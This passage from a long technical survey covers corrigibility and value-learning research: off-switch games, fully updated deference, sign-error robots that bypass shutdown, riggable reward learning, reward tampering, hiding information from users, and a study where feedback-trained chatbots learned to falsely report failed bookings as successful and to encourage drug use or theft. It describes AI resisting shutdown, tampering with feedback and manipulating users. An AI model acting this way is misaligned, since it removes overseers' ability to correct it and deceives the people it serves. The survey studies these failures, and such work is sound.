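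A designer could keep σ high by making the robot less sure than its evidence warrants. In simulations, this made the robot more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when more actions were available. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance, since a robot that is too certain won't defer to an irrational person and one that is too uncertain will be too inefficient to help her.

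The model also assumes that delay does not reduce the value of waiting. In the first example, the robot would act without waiting if delay reduced that value by more than 4. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds two reasons why an agent might not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn what people actually prefer.

### Fully updated deference

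The robot's tolerance for human error fell from 40% to 1% only because it learned more. An agent is fully updated when it has learned all it expects to learn about the true value. Such an agent has no more reason to defer than one with a fixed goal, which is called the problem of fully updated deference. Yudkowsky and his organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised this problem as an objection to the assistance-game approach of Russell's group at Berkeley.

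Astral Codex Ten illustrates the argument with an AI that has three theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips and yellow staples. With some numbers added, it goes like this:

1. *The AI is unsure, and no single result satisfies every candidate.* Each theory starts with a probability of 1/3. The best result under the right theory scores 1, and the best results under the other two score 0.
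2. *What people do is evidence.* The AI starts making blue paperclips, and its programmers lunge for the off switch. It concludes that blue paperclips are wrong, which leaves the other two theories at 1/2 each.
3. *Shutdown is better than guessing.* If the AI picks one of the two theories, or makes half of each product, it expects a score of 0.5. If it lets people switch it off, they will go on to pursue what they want themselves. The AI thinks this would score 0.7, so it prefers shutdown to guessing. With a thousand equally likely theories, a guess would score only 0.001, and shutdown would look better still.
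4. *Learning first is better than shutdown.* The AI could also refuse to be switched off, find out which theory is right, and then pursue that one itself. If finding out costs 0.05, this scores 0.95.
5. *A fully updated AI acts as if it had a fixed utility function.* If some doubt remains that no evidence can settle, the AI pursues a fixed average of the theories still in play and, as with fixed weights in Dewey's formula, has reason to defend it.
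6. *The AI can foresee this.* It doesn't need to have learned anything yet. If it expects to score 0.95 by staying on and 0.7 by shutting down, it has a reason to protect itself today.

In the blog's version of the story, the AI then asks people what their favourite colour is. They say red, and it kills them all and fills the universe with red paperclips. They answered truthfully and the AI drew the right conclusion by its own rules, but nobody wanted a universe full of paperclips of any colour.

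Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already pointed out that the person in their game is the robot's only source of information about U, and that a robot with another source might disable its switch, learn what it needed and then decide. In the first example, with a person who errs 10% of the time, waiting for her is worth 5. If finding out U elsewhere reduces the payoff by 0.5, disabling the switch and finding out is worth 5.5. The robot would then wait for her only if she erred no more than 5% of the time, compared with 40% without the other source.

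Limiting what the AI can learn from people probably won't keep it deferring to them. If the AI believes that their behaviour reveals nothing about which theory is right, it also has no reason to think they would choose well under the right theory on their own. If people instead do something fairly good under every remaining theory, watching them won't tell the AI which is right, but a more capable AI could probably find something better under all of them.

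### If the learning rule is right

Russell's main reply was that the example's assumptions guarantee the bad result. An AI becomes sure that people want paperclips only if its starting beliefs gave every other possibility a probability of zero. He would start the AI with a weak prior that leaves many possibilities open and let it converge gradually. In the meantime, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing.

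Yudkowsky answered that the AI may stop exploring while it still has plenty of doubts, because it stops once it expects further evidence to be worth less than the effort of collecting it. He worries that any learning rule people currently know how to write down would leave the average of its remaining beliefs far from what people value.

Russell also questioned step 4, because "do nothing and keep observing" is itself an action that the AI can announce like any other. He saw no problem if observing is sure to be harmless. But if it might do harm, for example by using scarce resources or blocking the train tracks, the AI can't be sure people would allow it, so it has a reason to ask first.

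Uncertainty about its values helps an AI accept correction only if it can treat a person's objection as evidence that it is wrong. Suppose the AI calculates that staying on scores 0.95 and shutdown scores 0.7, so a rational person who understood its plan would leave it on. If she switches it off, either she has made a mistake or the calculation is wrong. An AI that takes seriously the chance that its learning rule is wrong can treat her decision as evidence of that. If it has ruled out that chance, it must conclude that she is mistaken, and it will give her objection less weight the more confident it is in the plan.

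If the learning rule is right, it does little harm when the AI stops deferring. A fully updated AI would want what people want, so they would have little reason to stop it. It would still have some use for an off switch, because people may know facts that it doesn't. For example, an AI may know exactly how much its owner values the harvest but not know that children are playing in the scrub. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note in a footnote that a robot with the right utility function can still choose something disastrous if it lacks one key piece of information.

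A forum post, *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?*, divides the task into an easy step and a hard one. The easy step is to learn what people value, which is part of learning about the world. Even a hostile AI would learn this, if only to deceive people. The hard step is to write a rule that picks people's values out of everything the AI knows and makes it pursue them. The post notes that aliens could use the same laws of probability as we do but would need a different rule for this step.

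Russell thought this understated the progress. If someone asks for the square root of a trillion-digit number, a proven method for calculating it is a real answer, even though it isn't the number. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences, and that finding one would be progress towards an AI that nobody needed to correct. But he thought the rule would not make the AI correctable, because if the programmers had left out a line of code, the AI would not let them add it.

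They also disagreed about how bad a small error would be. Russell argued that if the AI maximized a utility function only 0.1% different from the true one, people would still get at least 99.9% of the utility they could have had, which is probably far more than they would get alone. This is true if "0.1% different" means that people lose 0.1% of the utility, but not necessarily if it means that one in a thousand of the things people need is missing from the function. An AI that cared about 999 of those things, but not about clean air, might use up all the air to get slightly more of everything else.

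*Astral Codex Ten* concludes that Russell's argument works unless the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct, in which case Yudkowsky's does. Designers who had a rule they trusted could reduce the risk by first running it in a system that learns but doesn't act, then checking what the system had learned. They would need to be able to read the result and recognize a mistake in it.

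### A robot with a sign error

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) worked out what happens when a programming error makes the model wrong. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) In his example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50, and only the person knows which.

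There is a 90% chance that the robot has the correct reward function and a 10% chance that a programmer typed a plus instead of a minus, so that the robot scores the risky action at 2 + 52θ. The faulty robot values the risky action at either 2 or 54, so it prefers this action whatever it believes about θ. It is uncertain about what the person wants and learns from her orders, but neither affects what it does.

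In 5% of cases the robot is faulty *and* θ is 1, and the person loses 50. This lowers the expected result by 2.5, which is more than the most she could gain in the other cases. Carey then adds an off switch that she can use after the robot has started on the risky action but before it does any harm:

| Version of the game | What the faulty robot does | Can the person expect a positive result? |
|---|---|---|
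| The robot decides whether to obey a shutdown order | Ignores the order | No |
| Fixed code makes it obey | Shuts down | Yes |
| Fixed code, but it can go round the place where the switch works | Goes round | No |
| The same, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a robot without the fault | No, exactly zero |
| The same, with the reward set to match what it expects from carrying on; going round costs slightly more | Shuts down | Yes |
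| The same, but going round brings a slight gain | Goes round | No |

In the second version, the person can always order the safe action and then order a shutdown if the robot disobeys. This gets her 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, an average of 0.9. The matching reward in the last two versions is a form of *utility indifference*, an older idea for making an agent not care whether someone switches it off. It is fragile here because a tiny advantage, such as being able to reuse the switch's parts, is enough to change the robot's decision.

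Carey picked numbers that make the loss large. If the bad outcome meant a loss of less than 29 instead of 50, the person could expect a positive result even without a switch. But a faulty robot would still ignore her shutdown order, because whether it obeys doesn't depend on how much she stands to lose.

The robot can't reliably catch such errors by checking its own predictions. Carey considers an earlier proposal in which the robot follows orders for a trial period, tests how well its model predicts them, and acts on its own only if the model predicts well. Suppose the robot can't tell a good action from a bad one and gives both the same label. Whenever the person orders the good action, the robot records a correct prediction. After the trial period, it repeats the bad action indefinitely.

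Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs about U are correct, so these examples don't contradict it. Carey objects that people need an off switch most when the rest of the system has failed, but this off switch works only if the system has no critical errors. He recommends a small shutdown module whose code someone can rigorously verify. The module should be able to override the rest of the system, which should have no incentive to remove it and some small incentive to keep it.

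### When the AI knows something the person doesn't

An AI can also fail to defer when nobody has made a mistake. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models a rational person and a rational AI who want the same thing but each know something the other doesn't.

In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI doesn't, but it knows whether the code for the job is "legacy" code, which works on 1.0, or "modern" code, which works on 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

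| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the AI always waits for the human's permission. She can't tell which code it has. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. Always waiting is worth 1 on average across the two versions.

They do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. She still refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 7/4, the most they can achieve without talking to each other. The AI therefore bypasses her half the time, even though she is rational and it wants what is best for her.

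Garber and colleagues prove that if the person knows everything relevant that the AI knows, always waiting for her is an optimal policy for the AI. They also prove that never waiting is optimal if the AI knows everything relevant that she knows. The second result fits Yudkowsky's argument, since an AI that has learned her values and every fact she knows no longer needs to wait for her.

Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the AI defer less. In another version of the game, there are three operating systems, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. If she can see only the first digit, the AI always waits. If she can see the full number, it waits for one type of code and runs the other at once. From this she can infer which type it has, and she can now use that information to choose between 1.0 and 1.1. The average rises from 1 to 4/3.

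Letting the AI say a little more can also make it wait less often. In one family of games, a single extra message turns an AI that always waits into one that almost never does. But if the AI can tell the human everything it has seen, it can always wait without losing anything. In the file-deletion game, it only has to tell her which type of code it has. She would then run the code only when it matched her system, for an average payoff of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2.

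In these games, both players do better on average when the AI bypasses the person. This becomes dangerous when combined with Carey's problem, because an AI that acts without asking when its model implies it should will also do so when the model is wrong.

### Deference that doesn't rest on uncertainty

Soares and colleagues approached the problem differently in 2015, in a paper called *Corrigibility*. They asked for an agent that:

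1. shuts down when someone presses its button;
2. doesn't try to stop people from pressing the button;
3. doesn't press the button itself or get someone else to press it;
4. builds only successors that also obey shutdown commands;
5. otherwise pursues its normal goal.

These conditions don't mention uncertainty, so an agent could in principle meet them even if it were completely sure of its goal. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) notes that Soares and colleagues proved their own designs failed the fourth condition. Another early idea, which the *AGI Safety Literature Review* calls ignorance, was to build agents that behave as if nobody will ever switch them off. In one sense this is equivalent to indifference. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems about why the task is hard. They suggest that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often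 try to cause the button to be pressed or prevent it from being pressed, even when they lose something by doing so.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, argues that the problem comes from putting every objective into one reward. He proves that no single reward function can meet all five conditions in every environment where an agent that shuts down gets no further reward, disasters still give the agent a little reward, and tampering with its reward yields more than any task. The result is not very surprising given those assumptions, but a poorly specified reward could easily have these features.

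His solution is to give the agent five separate scores, in order of priority:

1. *Deference*: +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or for switching itself off.
2. *Access to the switch*: a penalty for changing whether the off switch works.
3. *Truthfulness*: +1 if everything the agent says is true, −1 otherwise.
4. *Low impact*: a version of attainable utility preservation that works with the agent's beliefs about the world.
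5. *The task*.

The agent adds up these scores, with weights chosen so that no gain on the task can make up for a violation higher on the list. Suppose the task score runs from −10 to +10 and has a weight of 1, so the agent can gain at most 20 on the task by acting without approval. If deference has a weight of 100 and acting without approval lowers the deference score by 2, the agent loses 200.

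Nayebi proves that in a one-round off-switch game, the best policy for this agent is always to wait, keep the switch working, tell the truth and avoid irreversible side effects. The proof doesn't depend on how sure the agent is about the person's values, how rational she is or what each of them knows. So a fully updated agent would still wait, and in the file-deletion game it would do so for both kinds of code. Waiting would lower the average from 7/4 to 1 if the agent couldn't speak, but raise it to 2 if it could truthfully name the type of code.

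An agent built this way needs somebody to approve everything it does. A land AI, for example, would ask before sowing each field, and its owner would have to consider every request carefully. Deference alone doesn't make the results good, since Nayebi shows that an agent can meet the conditions for corrigibility and still do harm on average. His proof that people benefit assumes that the person switches the agent off whenever she has reason to expect its action to be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown itself does no harm on average.

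The guarantee also weakens quickly when the agent acts more than once. The proof for many rounds allows for errors in the learned scores and gives an upper limit on the chance that the agent will act without approval, lie or do something irreversible. But it requires weights that make each safety margin more than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the combined maximum size of the weighted scores, where γ is the discount factor. The margin for low impact can't be more than a quarter of that total, so γ has to be below 1/9, which means the agent gives very little weight to anything beyond its next step. With γ at 0.1, the limit after ten rounds is more than a billion times the error relative to the safety margins, so the error would have to be tiny for the limit to be useful. The proof that people benefit over many rounds also requires every safe round to be worth at least as much as the best possible single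 round.

Nayebi also proves that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary agent, such as one altered by a hacker, will ever break the rules. Such a method would solve the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given computer program will ever stop, which no program can do in every case. But it is feasible to check whether an agent breaks the rules within a limited number of steps.

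Carey's objection applies here too, because a sign error in the deference score would produce an agent that never waits. But checking whether an agent waited for approval is much easier than checking whether it has understood human values. The scores for truthfulness and impact are harder to get right, and Nayebi expects most of the remaining work to be learning them accurately.

Other recent designs make different compromises. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a method for turning any goal into one that accepts updates, so the agent doesn't already have to be pursuing human utility. *The Oversight Game* (2025) lets an AI choose between acting and asking, and treats the off-switch game as a special case. The AI learns through rewards to ask, and how much it defers depends on the situation. This makes it less of a burden than an agent that always waits, but its habit of asking is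 only as reliable as the rewards it learned from. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as an assistance game and combines the AI's uncertainty with priorities that let some considerations outrank any amount of others.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) deliberately breaks the third of the 2015 conditions by giving the AI the goal of being switched off. The shutdown button is outside an inner sandbox, and the AI should become able to break out and press it, which would warn people, before it can do anything dangerous. Proving that this works would require strong assumptions: that the AI's abilities don't jump past this warning stage, that it really has the shutdown goal, and that people don't continue as before after it shuts itself off.

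*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the third condition for another reason. Perhaps an AI *should* encourage people to shut it down if it finds that its own actions are about to cause a catastrophe. The paper also requires obedience only in specified circumstances, so the self-driving car could ignore the toddler. Someone then has to specify those circumstances, and the AI has to recognize them.

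It is also unclear whether ordinary training could produce stable deference without any of these designs. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes AI researcher Paul Christiano's proposal that rewarding deference and penalizing attempts to avoid shutdown could lead an AI to correct its own remaining errors and become more corrigible over time. Others fear that training will produce systems that behave well in order to protect the goals they already have. According to the paper, no result so far shows which outcome is more likely.

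## Can an agent steer the evidence about what it should value?

An AI that learns its values from its owner can often guess her answer to a question before asking it, and it may be able to affect that answer by how it asks. If one answer would give it an easier job than another, it may have a reason to seek that answer or to avoid asking.

Armstrong calls steering this evidence *motivated value selection*. An agent can do it without lying, by choosing whom to ask, waiting until they are tired, or wording the question ambiguously. It can also choose its examples. People tend to react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train onto one person than to pushing someone in front of the train, although the two cases are formally similar. An AI that has to generalize from a few cases could ask about whichever one supports the rule it prefers.

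### Cake or death

Armstrong's main example borrows from an Eddie Izzard comedy sketch. An agent thinks it equally likely that it should value baking cakes or causing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death is worth 1 if it is the right thing to produce. The agent can also ask which is right before it acts.

Suppose the agent already knows that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will value only cake, bake one, and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will stay undecided, cause three deaths, and score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. So it doesn't ask. It judges each future by the values it would have in that future, as Dewey's formula requires, but it still goes wrong because its values change only when it hears the answer, even if it already knows what the answer will be.

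If the agent's values were ordinary beliefs, it would already be certain that cake is the right value, since its present belief would have to equal the average of the beliefs it expects to have later. Armstrong calls this requirement "conservation of expected ethics" and shows that it isn't enough to stop an agent from steering the evidence. Suppose the agent will be able to make either three of one thing (the easy one) or one of the other (the hard one), and will find out which is which before it acts. While it thinks the two values are equally likely, it plans to make three of the easy thing and expects to score 1.5. It then learns that someone reliable is about to say "the right value is the hard one". After hearing this, it would make one of the hard thing and score 1, so it would rather not hear it. Yet the agent meets the requirement, because its belief in cake is 0.5 now and will still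 be 0.5 right after the announcement, when it won't yet know whether cake is the hard one.

Armstrong therefore requires the averages to match given any fact h as well, such as "deaths are easy". For every candidate value u and action a:

E[P(u is right | h, a)] = P(u is right | h)

An agent that meets this condition and judges its future acts by its future values never gains by avoiding free information about what it should value. But Armstrong gives no general way to build one, and he suspects the condition may be too strict to be useful.

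### Compensating an agent for a change of values

His remedy extends utility indifference from shutdown to changes of values. Suppose the agent is maximizing u and people tell it to switch to v. From then on it maximizes:

v − E(v | switch) + E(u | no switch)

The last term is the score the AI would have expected if something had blocked the order. Suppose the AI that manages land expects a score of 10 if it keeps serving the harvest and 8 if it switches to wildlife. After the switch, its score is the wildlife result minus 8 plus 10. This averages 10, the same as if it had kept serving the harvest, so it has no reason to block the owner's order or to provoke it.

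The drawback is that the agent doesn't care about values it has yet to adopt. Suppose the AI knows that its owner will tell it tomorrow to protect wildlife. Clearing the scrub tonight would give a harvest worth 10.1, compared with 10 if it waited. It clears the scrub to gain the extra 0.1. The wildlife result falls to −100, but the compensation covers the whole loss. Armstrong says that indifference requires this behaviour, though it may be undesirable. In effect, the agent tracks its owner's values only weakly. It also has no desire to find out what they are, and adding one would upset the balance that makes it indifferent.

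### Which parent to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines more generally what it means for an agent to steer its own learning. Let h be a complete history of what the agent did and observed. A learning process ρ gives each reward function R a probability, P(R | h, ρ), after h. The environment μ determines how the world responds to the agent, and ξ is the agent's prior over environments.

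The process is *uninfluenceable* if some rule η assigns reward functions to environments, with probabilities if need be, so that:

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ)

The history then matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. The agent can find out the right reward function sooner or later, but it can't change which one is right.

The process is *riggable* if the agent can change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. To check, take any partial history h_m and any policy π (a rule for choosing actions) and calculate the average reward function:

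Σ_h P(h | h_m, π, ξ) · Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R

If the result is the same for every policy, the process is unriggable.

Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. A child who decides on banking can expect a reward of 10, and one who decides on medicine a reward of 1. Whether the child can steer the process depends on what the child believes about the parents:

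| What the child believes | What choosing a parent does | The process is |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but may say either career | Nothing, since both would reveal the same fact | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent may say either, independently | Can change the answer, but not its average | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Settles the career | Riggable |

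A child with the last belief isn't learning anything, and will even give up reward to get the convenient answer. If asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 whichever career is right, the child still asks her, because that gives 10 − 1 = 9 instead of 1. Judged by either reward function, asking the father would have been better by 1.

If the parents answer independently, the child can't be learning a fact about the world from their answers. In some possible world, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If each parent's answer always settled the matter, banking and medicine would both have to be the one right career in that world, which is impossible.

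Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the goal so that it wants its own side to lose. Whether or not it does this, it is equally likely to end up wanting white or black to win, so the process is unriggable. The agent reverses the goal because losing at chess is much easier than winning.

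Armstrong and colleagues prove several results that connect these ideas:

- Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable.
- If the process is unriggable, the agent's best policy is never certain to do worse than another policy by every reward function it could learn.
- If the process is riggable, there is some way of relabelling the reward functions that makes the agent choose such a policy.
- Every unriggable process has the same average reward function, after each history, as some uninfluenceable process over a large enough set of environments.

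The last result means that an agent with an unriggable process acts as if it were learning a fact about its environment, though that fact may be strange. For the child with independent parents, under the matching rule, if both parents would say "banker", the right reward function is 1.5 times the banker's minus half the doctor's. The arithmetic works, but this is not what people mean when they ask for career advice.

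They also trained simple agents on a small grid with a parent on either side, money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. Each step cost 0.1, and the mother's opinion counted as correct. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoided them and took the money. This choice was worth 4.9 by the agent's own undecided values, but its true score was −0.1, when the agent could have earned 0.9. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the agent still walked over to ask her, because only her spoken answer could change its values. When the parents were independent, the agent asked the father, who was nearer, and earned a true score of 2.45, whereas asking the mother would have earned 5.0.

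Their remedy is to make the agent's goal depend on what would have happened without its influence. If people tell an AI to maximize whatever reward they write in an envelope an hour from now, it can write the note itself. If they tell it to maximize what they *would* have written had they never switched it on, forging a note doesn't help, because the forgery isn't evidence of what they would have written. Somebody still has to define "asking" and "parent" in advance, precisely enough for a machine. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so making the process unriggable conflicts with the wish to correct the AI later.

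### Tracing the path from an action to a reward

A diagram can show where an agent might have a reason to tamper with its feedback. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, draw the agent's actions, its rewards and everything else that matters as points, with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. Here is such a path:

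action → feedback → stored reward function → reward

An agent that collects whatever reward arrives can gain by corrupting the feedback, since this changes how the system scores it. Now suppose the reward depends on what the person really wants, and the agent uses her feedback only to choose what to do:

action → feedback → agent's later action → reward

Feedback now affects the reward only through the agent's own choices, and false feedback would make those choices worse. The agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. (A missing path rules out an incentive, but a path that is present doesn't prove that the agent has one.)

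Everitt and colleagues compare several designs in a grid containing rocks and diamonds. People want diamonds, but the agent's stored reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. A person in the grid will correct the mistake if the agent goes past. The agent can also flip two switches that decide whether rocks and diamonds count for or against it. The best policy for each design is:

| What the agent maximizes | What it does |
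|---|---|
| Whatever reward arrives | Makes both count in its favour and collects both |
| Its present reward function, allowing for how a correction would change its later behaviour | Avoids the person and collects rocks |
| Its present reward function, planning as if no correction will ever come | Neither avoids the person nor touches the switches, and ends up collecting diamonds |
| What the person wants, with her correction as evidence | Goes straight to her, then collects diamonds |
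| The reward function it would have had if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

The agent that treats the correction as evidence depends on its designer's assumptions about how people's feedback reflects what they want. It can't learn those assumptions from experience, because it never observes the true reward. Assumptions that describe a person speaking freely won't fit someone the agent has bullied. The agent could also interrogate people by force to get more informative feedback. The agent in the last row doesn't need such assumptions if it can learn to predict what people would have done under the harmless policy. But it may ignore a real correction that people would not have made under that policy.

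Everitt and colleagues suggest combining two of the designs. The agent would learn by an uninfluenceable process but plan as if nobody will ever change that process. It would then have no reason to stop programmers from replacing the process, whereas an agent with Dewey's formula might resist.

### When a helpful AI hides things

Feedback also depends on what the human can see. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies assistance games in which the human and the AI each see only part of the world. The AI *interferes* with the human's observations if it takes an action that gives the human strictly less information than another action with the same immediate reward and effect on the world.

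An AI that shares a goal with a human often has a reason to be open with her. Suppose the AI tries to install some software, and the installation works half the time. She then decides whether to run an experiment that scores +1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. If she can't tell whether it works, she shouldn't run the experiment, and the score is 0. If the AI turns on error messages before installing, she runs the experiment only when it will succeed, and the average score is 0.5. The AI therefore does best by turning them on, even though they reveal its own failures.

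But even an AI that wants exactly what she wants should sometimes hide things from her. Suppose she is choosing a version of a program from a list, and only the AI knows which versions will work with her other software. If it can't speak to her, it should remove the others from the list. Each removal, judged alone, leaves her with less information, but if she knows the AI's policy, she can learn from the shorter list which versions will work. Emmons and colleagues prove that the person and the AI can always do as well as possible without interference, if interference is judged by the AI's whole policy rather than by each act. If the AI can send her unlimited free messages, it doesn't need to hide anything.

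The AI may also hide information from a person to make her choices more revealing. Suppose she is choosing between two computers that differ only in processor brand, which she hardly cares about. The AI will later have to choose for her between an ordinary computer and one built for graphics, a difference she cares about a lot. If it disguises one of the current computers as a graphics machine, her choice will be good evidence of her preference, even though she made it under a false impression. The AI doesn't need this trick if she can tell it what she prefers.

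The other reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose one of two settings is worth nothing and the other is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. She could learn which is better from a short summary, or also learn by how much from a long manual. If she is more likely to choose wrongly when less is at stake, as in the off-switch game's model of human error, her average result is 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. The manual does worse because she makes more mistakes when she knows the difference is only 1.

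None of these AIs is steering her towards a convenient value, so a rule against all interference would also rule out this kind of help. Hiding something from her need not make her beliefs unreliable if she knows the AI's policy. In practice she may not know it, and then she can't easily tell whether an AI is shortening the list to help her or to get its own way.

### What if the person's values can change?

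So far the owner's values have been fixed, even if the AI could distort the evidence about them. But real people's values change, and an AI can influence how. In the land example, an owner who loves wildlife can get at most 8, but one who loves harvests can get 10. An AI that maximizes her satisfaction therefore has a reason to talk her out of loving wildlife. This incentive depends on how the designer scaled the two columns, which is arbitrary. If the designer had doubled every number in the wildlife column, the AI would have a reason to talk her into loving wildlife instead.

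Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this by letting the reward parameters θ change over time. At each step, the AI's action affects both the next state of the world and the person's next θ:

T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the idea at first, so he scores the first step at −100. But that step turns him into a believer, and he scores each later step at +100. If the AI maximizes the sum of his satisfaction as he feels it at each step, and plans more than two steps ahead, it will always convert him.

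Using Bob's original values would prevent this, but the same rule fails for Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate being one. An AI that serves his original ambition will make him a poet and keep him one, even though he will then value each step as a poet at −10.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement the AI should use:

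| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards the AI for making her easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | Permits any influence that she ends up approving of |
| The person's at the start | Can lock in her first values, or make her miserable for their sake |
| That of the person she would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping her improve on that, and can still lead to unwanted influence |
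| Hers at each moment, but the AI must leave her values to develop as they would have without it | Often leaves the AI with nothing it may do |
| Hers now, with no planning ahead | Allows quick tricks such as clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
| That of one privileged version of her | Someone has to choose the version, and serving it may still change her into another |
| That of every version she could become | Often allows only inaction |

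The fourth answer resembles the envelope remedy, applied to a changing person. The last is their own proposal. If EU_θ(π) is the expected utility of policy π judged by θ, the AI may follow π only if, for every θ she could reach:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing)

Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that it can't improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another. This protects Bob, because his original self objects to the conspiracy theories. But his converted self would object to anything less than a steady supply of them, so the AI can't help either version of him.

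The mathematics alone can't identify a fixed value for the AI to track. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem desirable when the same numbers are given a different story. Many people would approve if the story were about a teacher who gets a reluctant pupil to love music. To tell the teacher from the conspiracy feed, the AI needs a standard for which changes in preferences are legitimate, and Bob's two sets of preferences don't provide one.

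The standard could come from the person. She might be happy to change her mind after learning new facts, but not after months of flattery. The AI could then aim at the values she would reach in ways she accepts, and it could be wrong about them, as external reference requires. Coherent extrapolated volition, which Carroll and colleagues class as a privileged version, is one such proposal. However, her views about which ways are acceptable can change too, and an AI might be able to change them. Eventually a designer must either fix a standard that the AI can't change or accept that there is no single value to track. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a definitive standard is possible, but they note that people manage to help their changing friends acceptably without one.

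### Chatbots trained on a thumbs-up

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tests what happens when a language model learns directly from users' approval. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that its makers had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated the chatbot's replies. The researchers then trained the chatbot on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations and repeated the process several times. The conversations covered personal problems, booking tickets, advice about risky choices, and politics, with about 128,000 openings.

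Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted that a ticket booking had failed. It learned instead to claim that the booking had succeeded, carry on as if nothing had happened, or suggest that the trip was a bad idea. It also learned to encourage users who wanted support for taking drugs or stealing.

In another test, only some of the users with personal problems rewarded this encouragement. Even when those who did made up just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. After this training, it scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

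Adding ordinary safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the behaviour but improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. Using another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before each round of training often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

When Williams and colleagues let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. This resembles motivated reasoning in people, though the written reasoning may not show how the model reached its answer.

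The chatbots had no uncertainty about what users valued and no goal beyond the ratings, so the experiment tests the case Yudkowsky warned about, in which the signal is the goal, rather than the kind of value learner Armstrong describes. It does show that a system can come to influence its evidence without anyone designing it to plan ahead, since most conversations lasted only one or two turns. Larger models, up to the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, also became more harmful.

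The main limitation is that every user was simulated. The researchers wrote the users' weaknesses into their instructions, and they concede that the advice task was unrealistic because users who took the harmful action always had a good experience. The results therefore don't show how many real people would reward such replies, though they suggest that the number might not have to be large. Training over conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to show whether longer planning makes the manipulation worse.

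## What if the true value is not among those the agent considers?

An AI can collect evidence without distorting it and still become sure of the wrong value because it never considered the right one. Suppose an AI that manages land considers only harvest and wildlife, but the owner cares most about an ancient villa buried under the scrub, which she has never mentioned.

The AI asks the owner about small jobs, such as cutting back a bush. It expects an owner who values harvest to say yes 80% of the time and one who values wildlife to say yes 20% of the time. This owner wants to protect the buried villa, and she says yes 60% of the time because both roots and digging damage its walls. Each yes multiplies the AI's odds on harvest by 4, and each no divides them by 4. The AI started 90% sure of harvest, or odds of 9 to 1. After six yeses and four noes, the odds are 9 × 4² = 144 to 1, or 99.3%.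 This exceeds the 99.1% threshold at which the AI stops asking and clears the scrub, so its machines go through the villa.

### Settling on the nearest wrong answer

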